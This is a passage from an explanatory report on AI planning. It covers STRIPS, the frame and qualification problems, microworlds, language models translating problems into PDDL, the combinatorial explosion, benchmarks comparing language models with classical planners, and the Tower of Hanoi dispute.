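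STRIPS found a difference between the current state and the goal, picked an action that would remove it, and treated that action's missing preconditions as new goals. Only TakeBananas(B) produces Have(bananas), and it requires the monkey to be at B and up high. ClimbUp(B) would get the monkey up high but requires the box to be at B. MoveBox(C, B) would bring the box there but requires the monkey to be at C, and Move(A, C) takes the monkey there. Reversing these steps gives the plan, which is to go to the box, push it under the bananas, climb up, and take them.

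When the monkey is on the floor, it and the box can each be in any of three places, which makes nine situations. The monkey can also be standing on the box in any of the three places, which brings the total to twelve before it has the bananas. A program could try every action in all twelve almost instantly.

Suppose somebody has glued the box to the floor. Adding the fact Glued(box) to the starting state changes nothing, because no action in the table mentions glue, and the program produces the same four steps. The monkey ends up at C, pushing a box that doesn't move. The researcher has to rewrite MoveBox to require an unglued box, and then the program correctly finds that no plan exists. A real monkey might pull harder or look for a stick, but the program can't, because nobody listed pulling or sticks.

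If the bananas are rotten, the monkey can carry out the plan and still have nothing to eat. The researcher wrote the goal Have(bananas) to stand for something like getting food, which works only if the bananas are good. A better goal would require fresh bananas, but this helps only if somebody already knows whether they are fresh. In basic STRIPS, any fact missing from the starting state counts as false, so if the description doesn't mention rot, the bananas count as fresh. Basic STRIPS can't express that the monkey doesn't know and should smell them first. Researchers later extended the language to cover partly unknown starting states, but a person still has to specify what might be unknown and which actions would reveal it.

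Each of these repairs takes a line or two. The difficulty is in knowing that glue or rot will matter before the plan fails.

### Brooks on who does the abstraction

Brooks used nearly the same puzzle in *Intelligence without representation*, with a hungry person, a chair and a banana out of reach. He observed that nobody poses this problem to a planner by showing it a photograph, though a small child could suggest what to do from one. Instead, the experimenter first discards almost everything in the scene and keeps a few atomic concepts, such as person, chair and bananas. Brooks called this abstraction "the essence of intelligence" and the hard part of the problem. Once the researchers have done it, the program has little left to do but search.

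Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, added that the right description depends on the task. To plan how to reach some bananas, symbols for the boxes, the bananas and which objects are above which are enough, but deciding whether the bananas are rotten takes quite a different description. A camera and a vision program therefore can't prepare one complete set of symbols for every later purpose, because whatever picks the symbols must take the task into account.

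A few early robots did have to build their own descriptions, and they give a rough idea of how the computation was divided between describing a problem and solving it. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes the Stanford Cart, the Stanford Research Institute's Shakey, and Hilare, a robot in Toulouse. All three built a model of their surroundings from sensor data and then planned within the model. Although the researchers had simplified the surroundings and used the most powerful computers they had, most of the processing time went into perceiving and building the model, and relatively little into planning and acting. Brooks was arguing against this way of building robots and did not break the time down further. The plans were also simple, mostly routes past obstacles, so the division might be different for a robot that had to work out a complicated schedule.

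Brooks thought abstraction was the hard part of intelligence, but his argument from evolution treats reason as simple. Both can be true only if abstraction is not part of reason, and Brooks did separate the two. He wanted robots to do without a central store of symbols and to deal with the world directly through their sensors, though he later protested that he had never ruled out all representation and that his robots could have "partial models of the world". Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, replied that a great deal of intelligent activity can go on without concepts, but that a creature without them can go only so far. If Kirsh is right, a robot that is to plan as people do must get its concepts from somewhere, and Brooks's remark about the simplicity of reason leaves out the work of getting them.

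### What stays the same after an action

The table for the monkey is short because of a convention that was new in 1970. Ordinary logic doesn't imply that an action leaves other things unchanged. In the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a red object is in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. From one rule about painting and one about moving, a logician can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because the rules don't exclude a change of colour during the move.

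The obvious remedy is to write down every non-effect, such as that moving doesn't change colour and painting doesn't change position. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra statements. The monkey's problem has five actions and five kinds of fact, which make 25 combinations. The actions change something in only six of these, so the other 19 would each need a statement. A robot with a hundred actions and a thousand properties would need nearly 100,000. This difficulty is the frame problem in its original, technical form.

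Keeping track of what an action left unchanged took computation as well as writing. An earlier system by Cordell Green treated planning as one long proof, so after every movement the program might have to prove again that a box was still in the same place. Nilsson and Fikes listed only the changes each action made, and their program assumed that everything else stayed the same. They expected this to cut the search drastically.

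The convention makes whoever writes the list responsible for including every change. If a cat is asleep on the monkey's box, MoveBox(C, B) moves the box but leaves the cat at C in the program's model. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with part of this problem by linking derived facts to the basic facts behind them, so that when a box moved, the program also deleted the fact that it was next to another box. A fact that nobody had linked would stay in the model after it stopped being true.

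Logicians wanted a general rule that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. The rule had to allow for exceptions nobody thought of in advance, such as an object changing color because it was moved into a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Logicians therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new facts can cancel old conclusions. After some awkward failures, these work well enough for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to call the technical problem more or less solved.

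Philosophers took up a wider version of this problem, which remains open. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the important consequence is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that a patch of shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write rules for what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then need rules for recognising the context, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw no end to this regress. One answer is that people often miss consequences, and a robot only needs to do as well as they do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this does not explain when the robot should stop looking for consequences.

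The size of the robot's memory may not be the obstacle. According to the encyclopaedia entry, a web search engine can find every page containing "banana" and "mandolin" among billions in a fraction of a second, so looking up facts can be quick even in an enormous store. But that speed doesn't explain how a system would work out that it should look up bananas and mandolins.

### What might prevent an action

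The glued box is an example of the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to work. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other, but however many conditions a programmer adds, somebody can think of another.

He showed how much this matters with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and if cannibals outnumber missionaries on either bank, the missionaries get eaten. Saul Amarel had described each state of the puzzle with just three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000, and at most 32 such triples exist, so the search is trivial. One solution takes eleven crossings.

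McCarthy asked how anyone gets from the English text of the puzzle to Amarel's three numbers. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, the section of his paper on the puzzle, he imagines posing it to someone who suggests walking to a bridge upstream. Told that there are no bridges, the man proposes a helicopter. Told the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The text excludes none of this, and the only sure way to exclude it all might amount to spelling out Amarel's three numbers in English.

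McCarthy's partial solution, circumscription, is a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. The programmer writes that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and the program assumes that the only obstacles are those its facts imply. If they imply none, it concludes that the boat can cross. If somebody then adds that the boat leaks, the program withdraws that conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. The same approach would help with the monkey's box. The program would drop its plan if it were told about the glue, provided it also had a general rule that glue prevents moving.

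Someone still has to supply such rules. When McCarthy applied the method to stacking blocks, he listed the possible obstacles himself, such as the object not being a block or having something on top of it. He acknowledged that the conclusion is only as good as the assumption that the program has taken every relevant fact into account. Convention guarantees this in a puzzle, but if six such people actually turned up at a river bank, McCarthy wrote, one would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis.

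### Why the microworlds did not join up

Around 1970, researchers at MIT tried to avoid these difficulties by building small artificial worlds, which they planned to connect later. Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, called them micro-worlds and described each as a "fairyland" so simplified that almost any statement about it would be false of the real world. They did not consider this a defect, since physicists also begin with rigid bodies and no friction.

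Minsky and Papert favoured organising particular knowledge over increasing general computing or deductive power as a route to intelligence, and the microworlds were meant to support that view. They reported that general theorem provers performed acceptably on small, carefully prepared bodies of knowledge but stalled as the restrictions were removed. A microworld would let researchers work out in full how knowledge about one small subject fits together.

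The most famous of them was the blocks world of SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program, which answered questions and carried out commands in English about toy blocks on a screen. Much like the monkey's room, it had objects, relations, actions and goals. Winograd also simplified it to suit the program. Blocks never rotated, and each one rested on whatever was directly below its centre of gravity. Each block therefore had exactly one support, so the program could not represent a simple bridge resting on two. The blocks world included a relation for ownership, but only as a token.

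Such choices made the worlds hard to combine. Joining the blocks world to a microworld about bridges would mean redefining "support", then revising every rule that relied on the old definition. Minsky and Papert remarked that the common-sense knowledge needed to get to the airport or change a tyre could fill a small book, and that each new problem area would fill another. They hoped that new problems would eventually need only a few extra facts, but did not expect this until a system had the breadth of knowledge a child gains at elementary school.

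In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his engineer brother Stuart gave a more radical explanation. They argued that real subworlds, such as business or the theatre, make sense only against the shared background of everyday human life. Subworlds elaborate that background, so nobody can build the background by combining them. Microworlds lack it entirely, and the brothers concluded that nobody could extend and combine them into the everyday world. By their account, Winograd himself had lost faith in the approach and was teaching Heidegger to his computer science students at Stanford.

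Fifteen years of disappointment is not enough evidence for the brothers' conclusion. It shows that people writing rules by hand did not succeed, but not whether another method could.

### Language models that write the formal problem

Researchers now also use language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, to translate English problem descriptions into a formal language. That language is usually PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which descends from STRIPS. One PDDL file lists the actions with their preconditions and effects, and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A classical planner such as Fast Downward then finds the plan. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, a 2026 paper on such translation, describes the approach as attractive because it separates two difficult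 problems, interpreting the language and solving the planning problem once a correct formal model exists.

The alternative is to have the language model write the plan itself. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) tested nine models on PDDL problems, and the two best, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, solved 63.4%. Both models are now well behind the best available. *PDDLCoder* (2026) tested both approaches on planning problems described in English, using the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash.

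| System | What the language model writes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | PDDL files, revised with the help of tools | 89.6% |
| Chain of thought | the plan itself, step by step | 74.5% |
| ISR-LLM | the plan itself, in a more elaborate procedure | 69.8% |
| NL2Plan | PDDL files | 45.3% |
| VML_PDDL | PDDL files | 34.9% |

A classical planner will normally solve a problem of moderate size if it receives a correct description, so most of the difference between 34.9% and 89.6% must come from how well the systems wrote the description. The two older translation systems also did worse than asking the model for a plan directly, although this ranking did not hold for every model tested. A PDDL file has to include every assumption, most of which a model can leave unstated when it writes a plan.

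The faults are often mundane. A repair prompt in *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) lists missing predicates, mismatched parentheses and inconsistent names for the model to fix, along with objects and predicates that don't match across the two files. Software can catch many of these, and several systems send the error message back to the model for another attempt, as in the prompts of *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025). A planner can't catch a file that is correct PDDL for the wrong problem, such as one that leaves out the glue on the monkey's table.

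These experiments mostly test translation, which is only part of what Brooks meant by abstraction. The problems in these collections typically come from domains that somebody had already formalised, so the English text contains the relevant facts and few others. Some prompts in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* supply the list of available actions. The glued box is closer to the setting of *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), in which the model doesn't have all the information at the start. Under one of that paper's prompts, when a plan turns out to be wrong, the model has to write new files that would solve the problem from the failed step onward.

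The translation step can take far more computation than the solving. PDDLCoder's higher success rate came with substantially more text for the model to read, because its tools kept returning whole PDDL files and plans. A rough calculation for the monkey gives an idea of the scale. DeepSeek-R1-7B, one of the models tested in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), has about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes roughly two operations per parameter, and the monkey's problem comes to perhaps 300 tokens of PDDL:

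2 × 7,000,000,000 operations × 300 tokens = 4,200,000,000,000 operations

Searching the twelve situations takes 120,000 instructions, allowing a generous 10,000 for each. On these figures, writing the problem down takes about 35 million times as many instructions as solving it.

That ratio applies to a toy problem and a general-purpose model. A smaller model trained only for this job might need far less computation, and on a large delivery-scheduling problem the planner's search could easily take more computation than the model does. But for the kind of puzzle that inspired the idea that reasoning needs little computation, nearly all of the computation goes into turning the problem into symbols, which researchers used to do in their heads.

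### Whether formulating a problem is reasoning

A defender of the claim that reasoning needs little computation can answer that none of this work is reasoning. Seeing a box is perception, and knowing that glue holds things down is knowledge. On this view, reasoning starts once the symbols are in place, and the monkey problem, with its twelve situations, shows how little computation it needs.

Some of the work of formulating problems is surely perception. But McCarthy's puzzle reaches the solver as text, so there is no scene to interpret, and he assumed that the English sentences and the relevant common sense had already been put into logic. He called the remaining step, from there to Amarel's three numbers, reasoning. It includes deciding that the boat works and that there is no bridge. This takes stored knowledge, but knowledge alone is not enough, because a person who knows about bridges,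 leaks and sea monsters has to set them all aside.

Minsky and Papert give an even clearer example, in which an engineer analyses a machine as if it were perfectly rigid and frictionless, and the equations give infinite resistance at one frequency. The engineer recognises this absurd result as a sign of a real resonance near that frequency, adds damping to make the model slightly more realistic, and solves the new equations there. Solving the equations is the part a program could have done in 1972. Choosing the model, judging what its failure means and choosing a better one are also reasoning in the ordinary sense of the word, and they are much of the engineer's job.

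If "reasoning" means only manipulating finished symbols, then it needs little computation for many small problems, though not for all, since Deep Blue's chess was already in symbols and still took millions of MIPS. But as Narayanan observed, many researchers generalise from success at chess to scientific research, running a company or even running a government. Manipulating finished symbols is a small part of that work, and somebody has to produce the symbols first.

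## What happens to search when the problem grows

Once somebody has put a problem into symbols, a program still has to search for the solution. The monkey's problem has only twelve situations, but larger problems of the same kind can have more than any computer could examine. AI researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion, and they usually demonstrate it with a simple version of the blocks world, in which labelled blocks stand in stacks on a table. Each move takes the top block of a stack and puts it on the table or on another stack. Each problem consists of a starting arrangement and a goal arrangement.

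Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways. One has all three on the table, six have a stack of two beside a single block, and six have all three in one stack. The number grows quickly as blocks are added.

| Blocks | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 501 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 |
| 20 | about 3 × 10²⁰ |

Twenty blocks have nearly as many arrangements as checkers has positions. A computer that listed a billion arrangements a second would need about 10,000 years to list them all.

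Yet anyone can solve a blocks-world problem of any size. You put every block on the table, then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so 20 blocks take at most 40 moves, and a program that uses this method doesn't search.

The method can waste moves. Taking the top block off a stack of ten and leaving it on the table needs only one move, but the method uses nine to take the stack apart and eight to rebuild the rest. A better version leaves a block alone if it and everything under it are already in place. Even then, finding the shortest plan can be difficult. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Each block is in the other's way, so one of them has to go on the table first. In a large problem many such conflicts overlap, and putting one well-chosen block on the table may resolve several of them. A program looking for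 the shortest plan has to work out which blocks to put there.

### The Lighthill report

In 1973 Sir James Lighthill made the combinatorial explosion a central argument against much of AI research. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* describes him as a famous hydrodynamicist from Cambridge who claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. The head of Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, had asked him for a survey to help the council decide which AI projects to support. The survey appeared in *Artificial Intelligence: a paper symposium* (1973) with comments from other scientists, including the AI researcher Donald Michie.

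Lighthill sorted AI research into practical automation, the study of the brain, and a middle category of robots and general problem solvers that was supposed to connect the two. He judged the middle category a failure. According to the encyclopaedia article *Lighthill report*, he found robots with hand-eye coordination and common-sense problem solving entirely disappointing, and chess programs no better than amateurs. He explained that general methods worked on small problems but quickly became too slow as the problems grew, so programmers had to add detailed rules of thumb for each particular problem. He expected researchers to abandon the middle category within 25 years, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess 24 years later.

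AI researchers could reply that much of their work went into limiting this explosion with heuristics. Samuel estimated that pruning and good move ordering in his checkers program cut the effective number of choices at each step from 6 to 2.6. Looking ten plies ahead then means examining about 14,000 positions instead of 60 million. At twenty plies the search still reaches 200 million positions, so the heuristics delayed the explosion without removing it. In the blocks world, by contrast, the rule of putting everything on the table removes the explosion completely.

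Lighthill's point that these rules were specific to each problem was fair in 1973, when programmers usually had to find them. Later planners generate some heuristics automatically. A common technique is to assume that actions never make any fact false, so a block that has moved is also still in its old place, and nothing ever gets in the way. The planner solves this easier version quickly and uses the number of steps to estimate how far it is from the goal. Language models are usually compared with LAMA, a planner that uses such estimates. LAMA can plan for elevators or delivery trucks without anyone writing a new heuristic, but its estimates are often poor, and it can run out of time on blocks-world problems that the table method solves immediately.

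### What the complexity results do and do not explain

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a type of problem grows with the problem's size. Three of its results are relevant to the tasks in this report.

J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that checkers on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete, so the work of deciding who wins from a given position can grow exponentially with the size of the board, whatever program is used.

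Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete. A program can decide whether a plan exists using a modest amount of memory, but most researchers believe that no program can always do so in less than exponential time. Plans can also be exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed.

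Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau showed in 1992 that finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems, including many in scheduling and packing, that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

These results refute the claim that reasoning needs little computation if reasoning includes finding perfect answers to problems of any size. But people who repeat the claim usually mean that a machine using little computation could reason roughly as well as a person, and the theorems are much less relevant to that.

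Worst-case complexity theorems describe the hardest cases of each size, and the cases that come up in practice may be much easier. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) cites a result by John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux that near-shortest blocks-world plans can be found in linear time, so doubling the number of blocks roughly doubles the work. The theorem about checkers also doesn't apply to the ordinary board, which has one fixed size. Schaeffer's team settled the game on that board by examining about one position in five million.

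People don't solve the hardest cases either. Nobody plays perfect checkers on a 100-by-100 board, and a person visiting six shops will accept a route that is a little longer than necessary. To reason as well as a person, a machine needs to find answers of the same quality on the same sort of problems.

The theorems' ranking of these problems also doesn't match the order in which computers succeeded at them. Every problem in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME, so by this measure checkers is at least as hard as planning, and planning is at least as hard as finding short blocks-world plans. If complexity had determined what computers could do, they should have succeeded at checkers last, but it was among the first successes of AI.

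### Language models and classical planners on the same problems

Planning problems are a useful test of language models because a program can check whether a plan works by replaying it. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a collection of planning problems that became a common test for language models.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) used the blocks world to test whether models were reasoning or relying on familiar words. In a disguised version, "pickup" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and the condition of a block being on the table became "planet". Many models did very badly on this version, though the disguise makes no difference to a classical planner, which treats names as arbitrary labels. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the standard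 problems, but that no ordinary language model reached 5% on the disguised ones.

Combinatorial explosion can't explain these failures. PlanBench's blocks-world problems have at most five blocks, so there are at most 501 arrangements, which a program can check in a fraction of a second.

In January 2025, *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues) stated that planners vastly outperformed language models for a fraction of the cost and time. The claim about performance soon went out of date because of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. By 2026 PlanBench was nearly solved. *Training the Orchestrator* reports 97.8% for a system built around the Gemini 3 Flash model and 94.9% for one built around a small model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. Running the controlling model cost 6 to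 8 cents per task in the first system and 0.4 cents in the second.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the blocks-world problems had as many as 477 blocks and needed plans of more than a thousand steps. A disguised version of the test replaced all the names with random strings. Each model had one attempt and no tools, while the planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. They have since extended the test to newer models.

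| System | Solved with ordinary names, of 360 | Solved with disguised names, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a section of the 2023 competition, so the best language model had overtaken the best planners on problems with ordinary names and nearly matched them on problems with disguised names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written working showed that it regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure despite the disguise, including the blocks world and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. This doesn't seem to have helped it much, because with disguised names it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised.

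The totals hide large differences between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best where the same few actions repeat. It solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, and 44 of the 45 about making sandwiches for children with allergies. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible, Gemini solved 15 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In the domain where planetary rovers have to divide up tasks, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34.

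In the blocks world, the model solved 34 of the 45 problems, and the three planners solved between 26 and 29. The model's working shows that it often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from there. A short program using that method would have solved all 45. The planners did worse because they searched, guided by general estimates that do not reveal the method. The model's training text probably described this method many times. Its lead therefore suggests that knowing a method can replace a great deal of search, but is weak evidence about how well the model searches.

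The same applies to other results in which language models beat planners. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 large blocks-world problems in about 102 seconds each, while the planner Fast Downward solved 13 within its 300-second limit. The researchers had deliberately chosen problems that were hard for classical planners.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked for more than a working plan. They tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest one, and gave the planners 60 seconds per problem. Each problem asked for one new stack made from blocks buried in different towers. One of the smaller problems has 50 blocks, which can stand in more than 10⁶⁸ ways. The two blocks it asks for have seven and three blocks on top of them. Removing a block takes two actions, unstacking it and putting it down, and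 two more actions place one target on the other:

2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 actions

No shorter plan exists, and finding this one requires careful reading of which block is on which, but no search. Gemini's successful answers used about 47 tokens of working for each action in the shortest plan, so this problem would take roughly a thousand tokens. The number of tokens grew in proportion to the length of the plan, while the number of arrangements grew far faster. On problems that required many blocks, both planners stopped succeeding at about 25 blocks, while Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100.

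Gemini was unreliable, though, solving about 58% of these many-block problems and only 21% with a shortest plan. When Bohnet and colleagues buried two of the wanted blocks in each tower, so that the model could no longer handle each tower separately, the share solved with a shortest plan fell to 10%.

The strongest models of late 2026 are much more reliable, but they still often miss the shortest plan. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) gave seven models four-by-four sliding puzzles, some with blocked squares, and asked for the shortest solution in a single answer without tools. The version without blocked squares has about ten trillion solvable positions. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every puzzle without an illegal move. On puzzles with shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves, they found a shortest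 solution 27%, 24% and 10% of the time, respectively. When the shortest solution took 50 or 60 moves, Astra used an average of 71 extra moves and Opus 5.5 used 99.

Cheng and Ling chose puzzles in which every move of a shortest solution brings a tile one step closer to its place. A search program can exploit this by discarding all moves that don't, which leaves few choices at each step. The models must have used some other method, which was dependable but wasteful. People who solve sliding puzzles usually do something similar, putting the tiles in place a few at a time.

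Planners still need far less computation than language models. The planners tested by Corrêa and colleagues ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically solved a problem within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens on the disguised problems than on the ordinary ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Where both kinds of system solve a problem, the language model uses orders of magnitude more energy. So language models have avoided the combinatorial explosion in many planning problems, but they use a large fixed amount of computation for each step.

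### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, disks of different sizes are stacked in order of size on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,048,575 for twenty.

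Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on this puzzle and three others. The other three were a row of checkers that must swap sides, a river crossing much like the missionaries and cannibals, and the blocks world. The researchers could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move. Each model answered 25 times at each size and could not run code.

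All the models did well on small puzzles and failed completely beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail completely at seven or eight disks. Near the point of failure, the models also wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for more. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the full method and they only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities.

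In a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen objected to the way the test scored answers. One move takes about ten tokens to write, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 12 or 13 disks at most and is bound to fail on longer puzzles. Lawsen also pointed out that the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat for three, so the models lost marks for not solving impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same criticism of the unsolvable cases.

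Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and dropped the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. But the output limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen attributed these failures to models cutting long answers short. In one replication, a model's output broke off with a remark that the pattern continued. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move came at about the 40th of 255. An answer that was only cut short would have been correct until it stopped. The models also failed at the river crossing with three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves.

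Lawsen asked models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi instead of listing the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models nearly always wrote a correct program for 15 disks in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise success rate. Listing the 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Shojaee and colleagues had also tested, could at least state the method but could not reliably carry it out for hundreds of steps in a row.

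Combinatorial explosion does not contribute to this failure. Eight disks have only 6,561 legal positions, and a solver who knows the method never has to choose between moves. As the number of disks grows, the solution gets longer, so the solver has more chances to make a slip.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in a model's internal calculations add up over a long repetitive task until one of them produces a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate, r, and the other counts the directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For two directions, it simplifies to:

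accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task. Each extra disk doubles c, so a smooth decline can look like a sudden collapse. With a made-up noise rate of 0.00005 and c counted in moves, the formula gives these values.

| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 26% |
| 9 | 511 | 7% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. In the Apple test, Claude's success rate fell from just under 80% at seven disks to almost zero at eight, a steeper drop than in this example. The formula shows that accumulated slips can look like a collapse, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

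If the failures come from accumulated errors, a system that catches each error as it happens should get much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with 20 disks. They gave every move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the method, the current position and the previous move. *LEAD* (2026) also describes isolating each step as a way to stop errors from building up in the text the model has already written. Meyerson and colleagues also had several copies answer each step, and accepted a move only when it was three votes ahead of any other. They threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong.

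With an error rate of about one in a thousand, a single copy working through the puzzle would make about a thousand mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance that a wrong move gets three votes ahead is about:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

Over a million moves, that leaves roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of any mistake. The errors were not perfectly independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting, but the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

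The experiment shows that language models can carry out a long procedure when another program divides the work into steps. It doesn't show that they can plan a million moves ahead, since the prompt contained the method. Corrêa and colleagues provide better evidence of progress on long answers. They gave GPT-5 no method, and it produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem in a single answer.

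Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, took the Apple results as strong evidence against language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of these models, conceded that many people also fail with eight disks. But he argued that computers exist to do such tedious work reliably, and that Herbert Simon had already solved the puzzle with AI in 1957. His forecast that models like these had little chance of leading to general intelligence asked a lot of one puzzle, and the models of 2026 no longer fail at the lengths he was discussing. His comparison with ordinary code is sounder. A complete solution in the Python programming language takes five lines:

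```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, end):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, end, spare)
        print(n, start, end)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, end)
```

At a generous 100 instructions per move, solving the puzzle with 20 disks takes about 105 million instructions. Samuel's IBM 704 could have done that in about 42 minutes, not counting the time to print the moves. A language model with seven billion parameters does about 14 billion operations to produce one token, more than 130 times as many as the program needs for the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues' system needed at least three million answers.

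Once somebody has found the method for this puzzle, carrying out the reasoning takes very little computation. Finding the method is a separate task, which language models can now often do. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write one program for each of 13 planning domains that would solve every problem in the domain. In the domain with the spanners, for example, the strategy is to walk from the shed to the gate, pick up every spanner on the way, and use a different one on each loose nut. The model also had to prove that its program always works, using Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check the proof. It succeeded in 12 of the 13 domains. The model's computation is then needed only once per domain, and each new problem takes only an ordinary program run. For each domain, however, the model was given a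 formal description of the actions, the conditions that every problem would satisfy, and the facts that would stay true throughout.

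## Why language needs stored knowledge as well as search

In a formal planning problem, each name stands for exactly one thing, so a planner works just as well when the names are random strings. Ordinary words often have several meanings, so a program that works from ordinary language has to choose among them before it can plan.

In the 1950s many researchers hoped that computers would soon translate between languages without human help. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) that they would not, and his main evidence was the sentence "The box was in the pen."

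In his example, a small boy looks for his toy box and finds it in the pen. A "pen" can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator has to choose because other languages almost certainly have different words for the two. Grammar doesn't help, since "pen" is a noun in both senses and can follow "in the" in either. The nearby words don't help either. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but only the first is likely to be about a writing pen. Readers choose correctly because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, and that nothing fits inside a thing smaller than itself.

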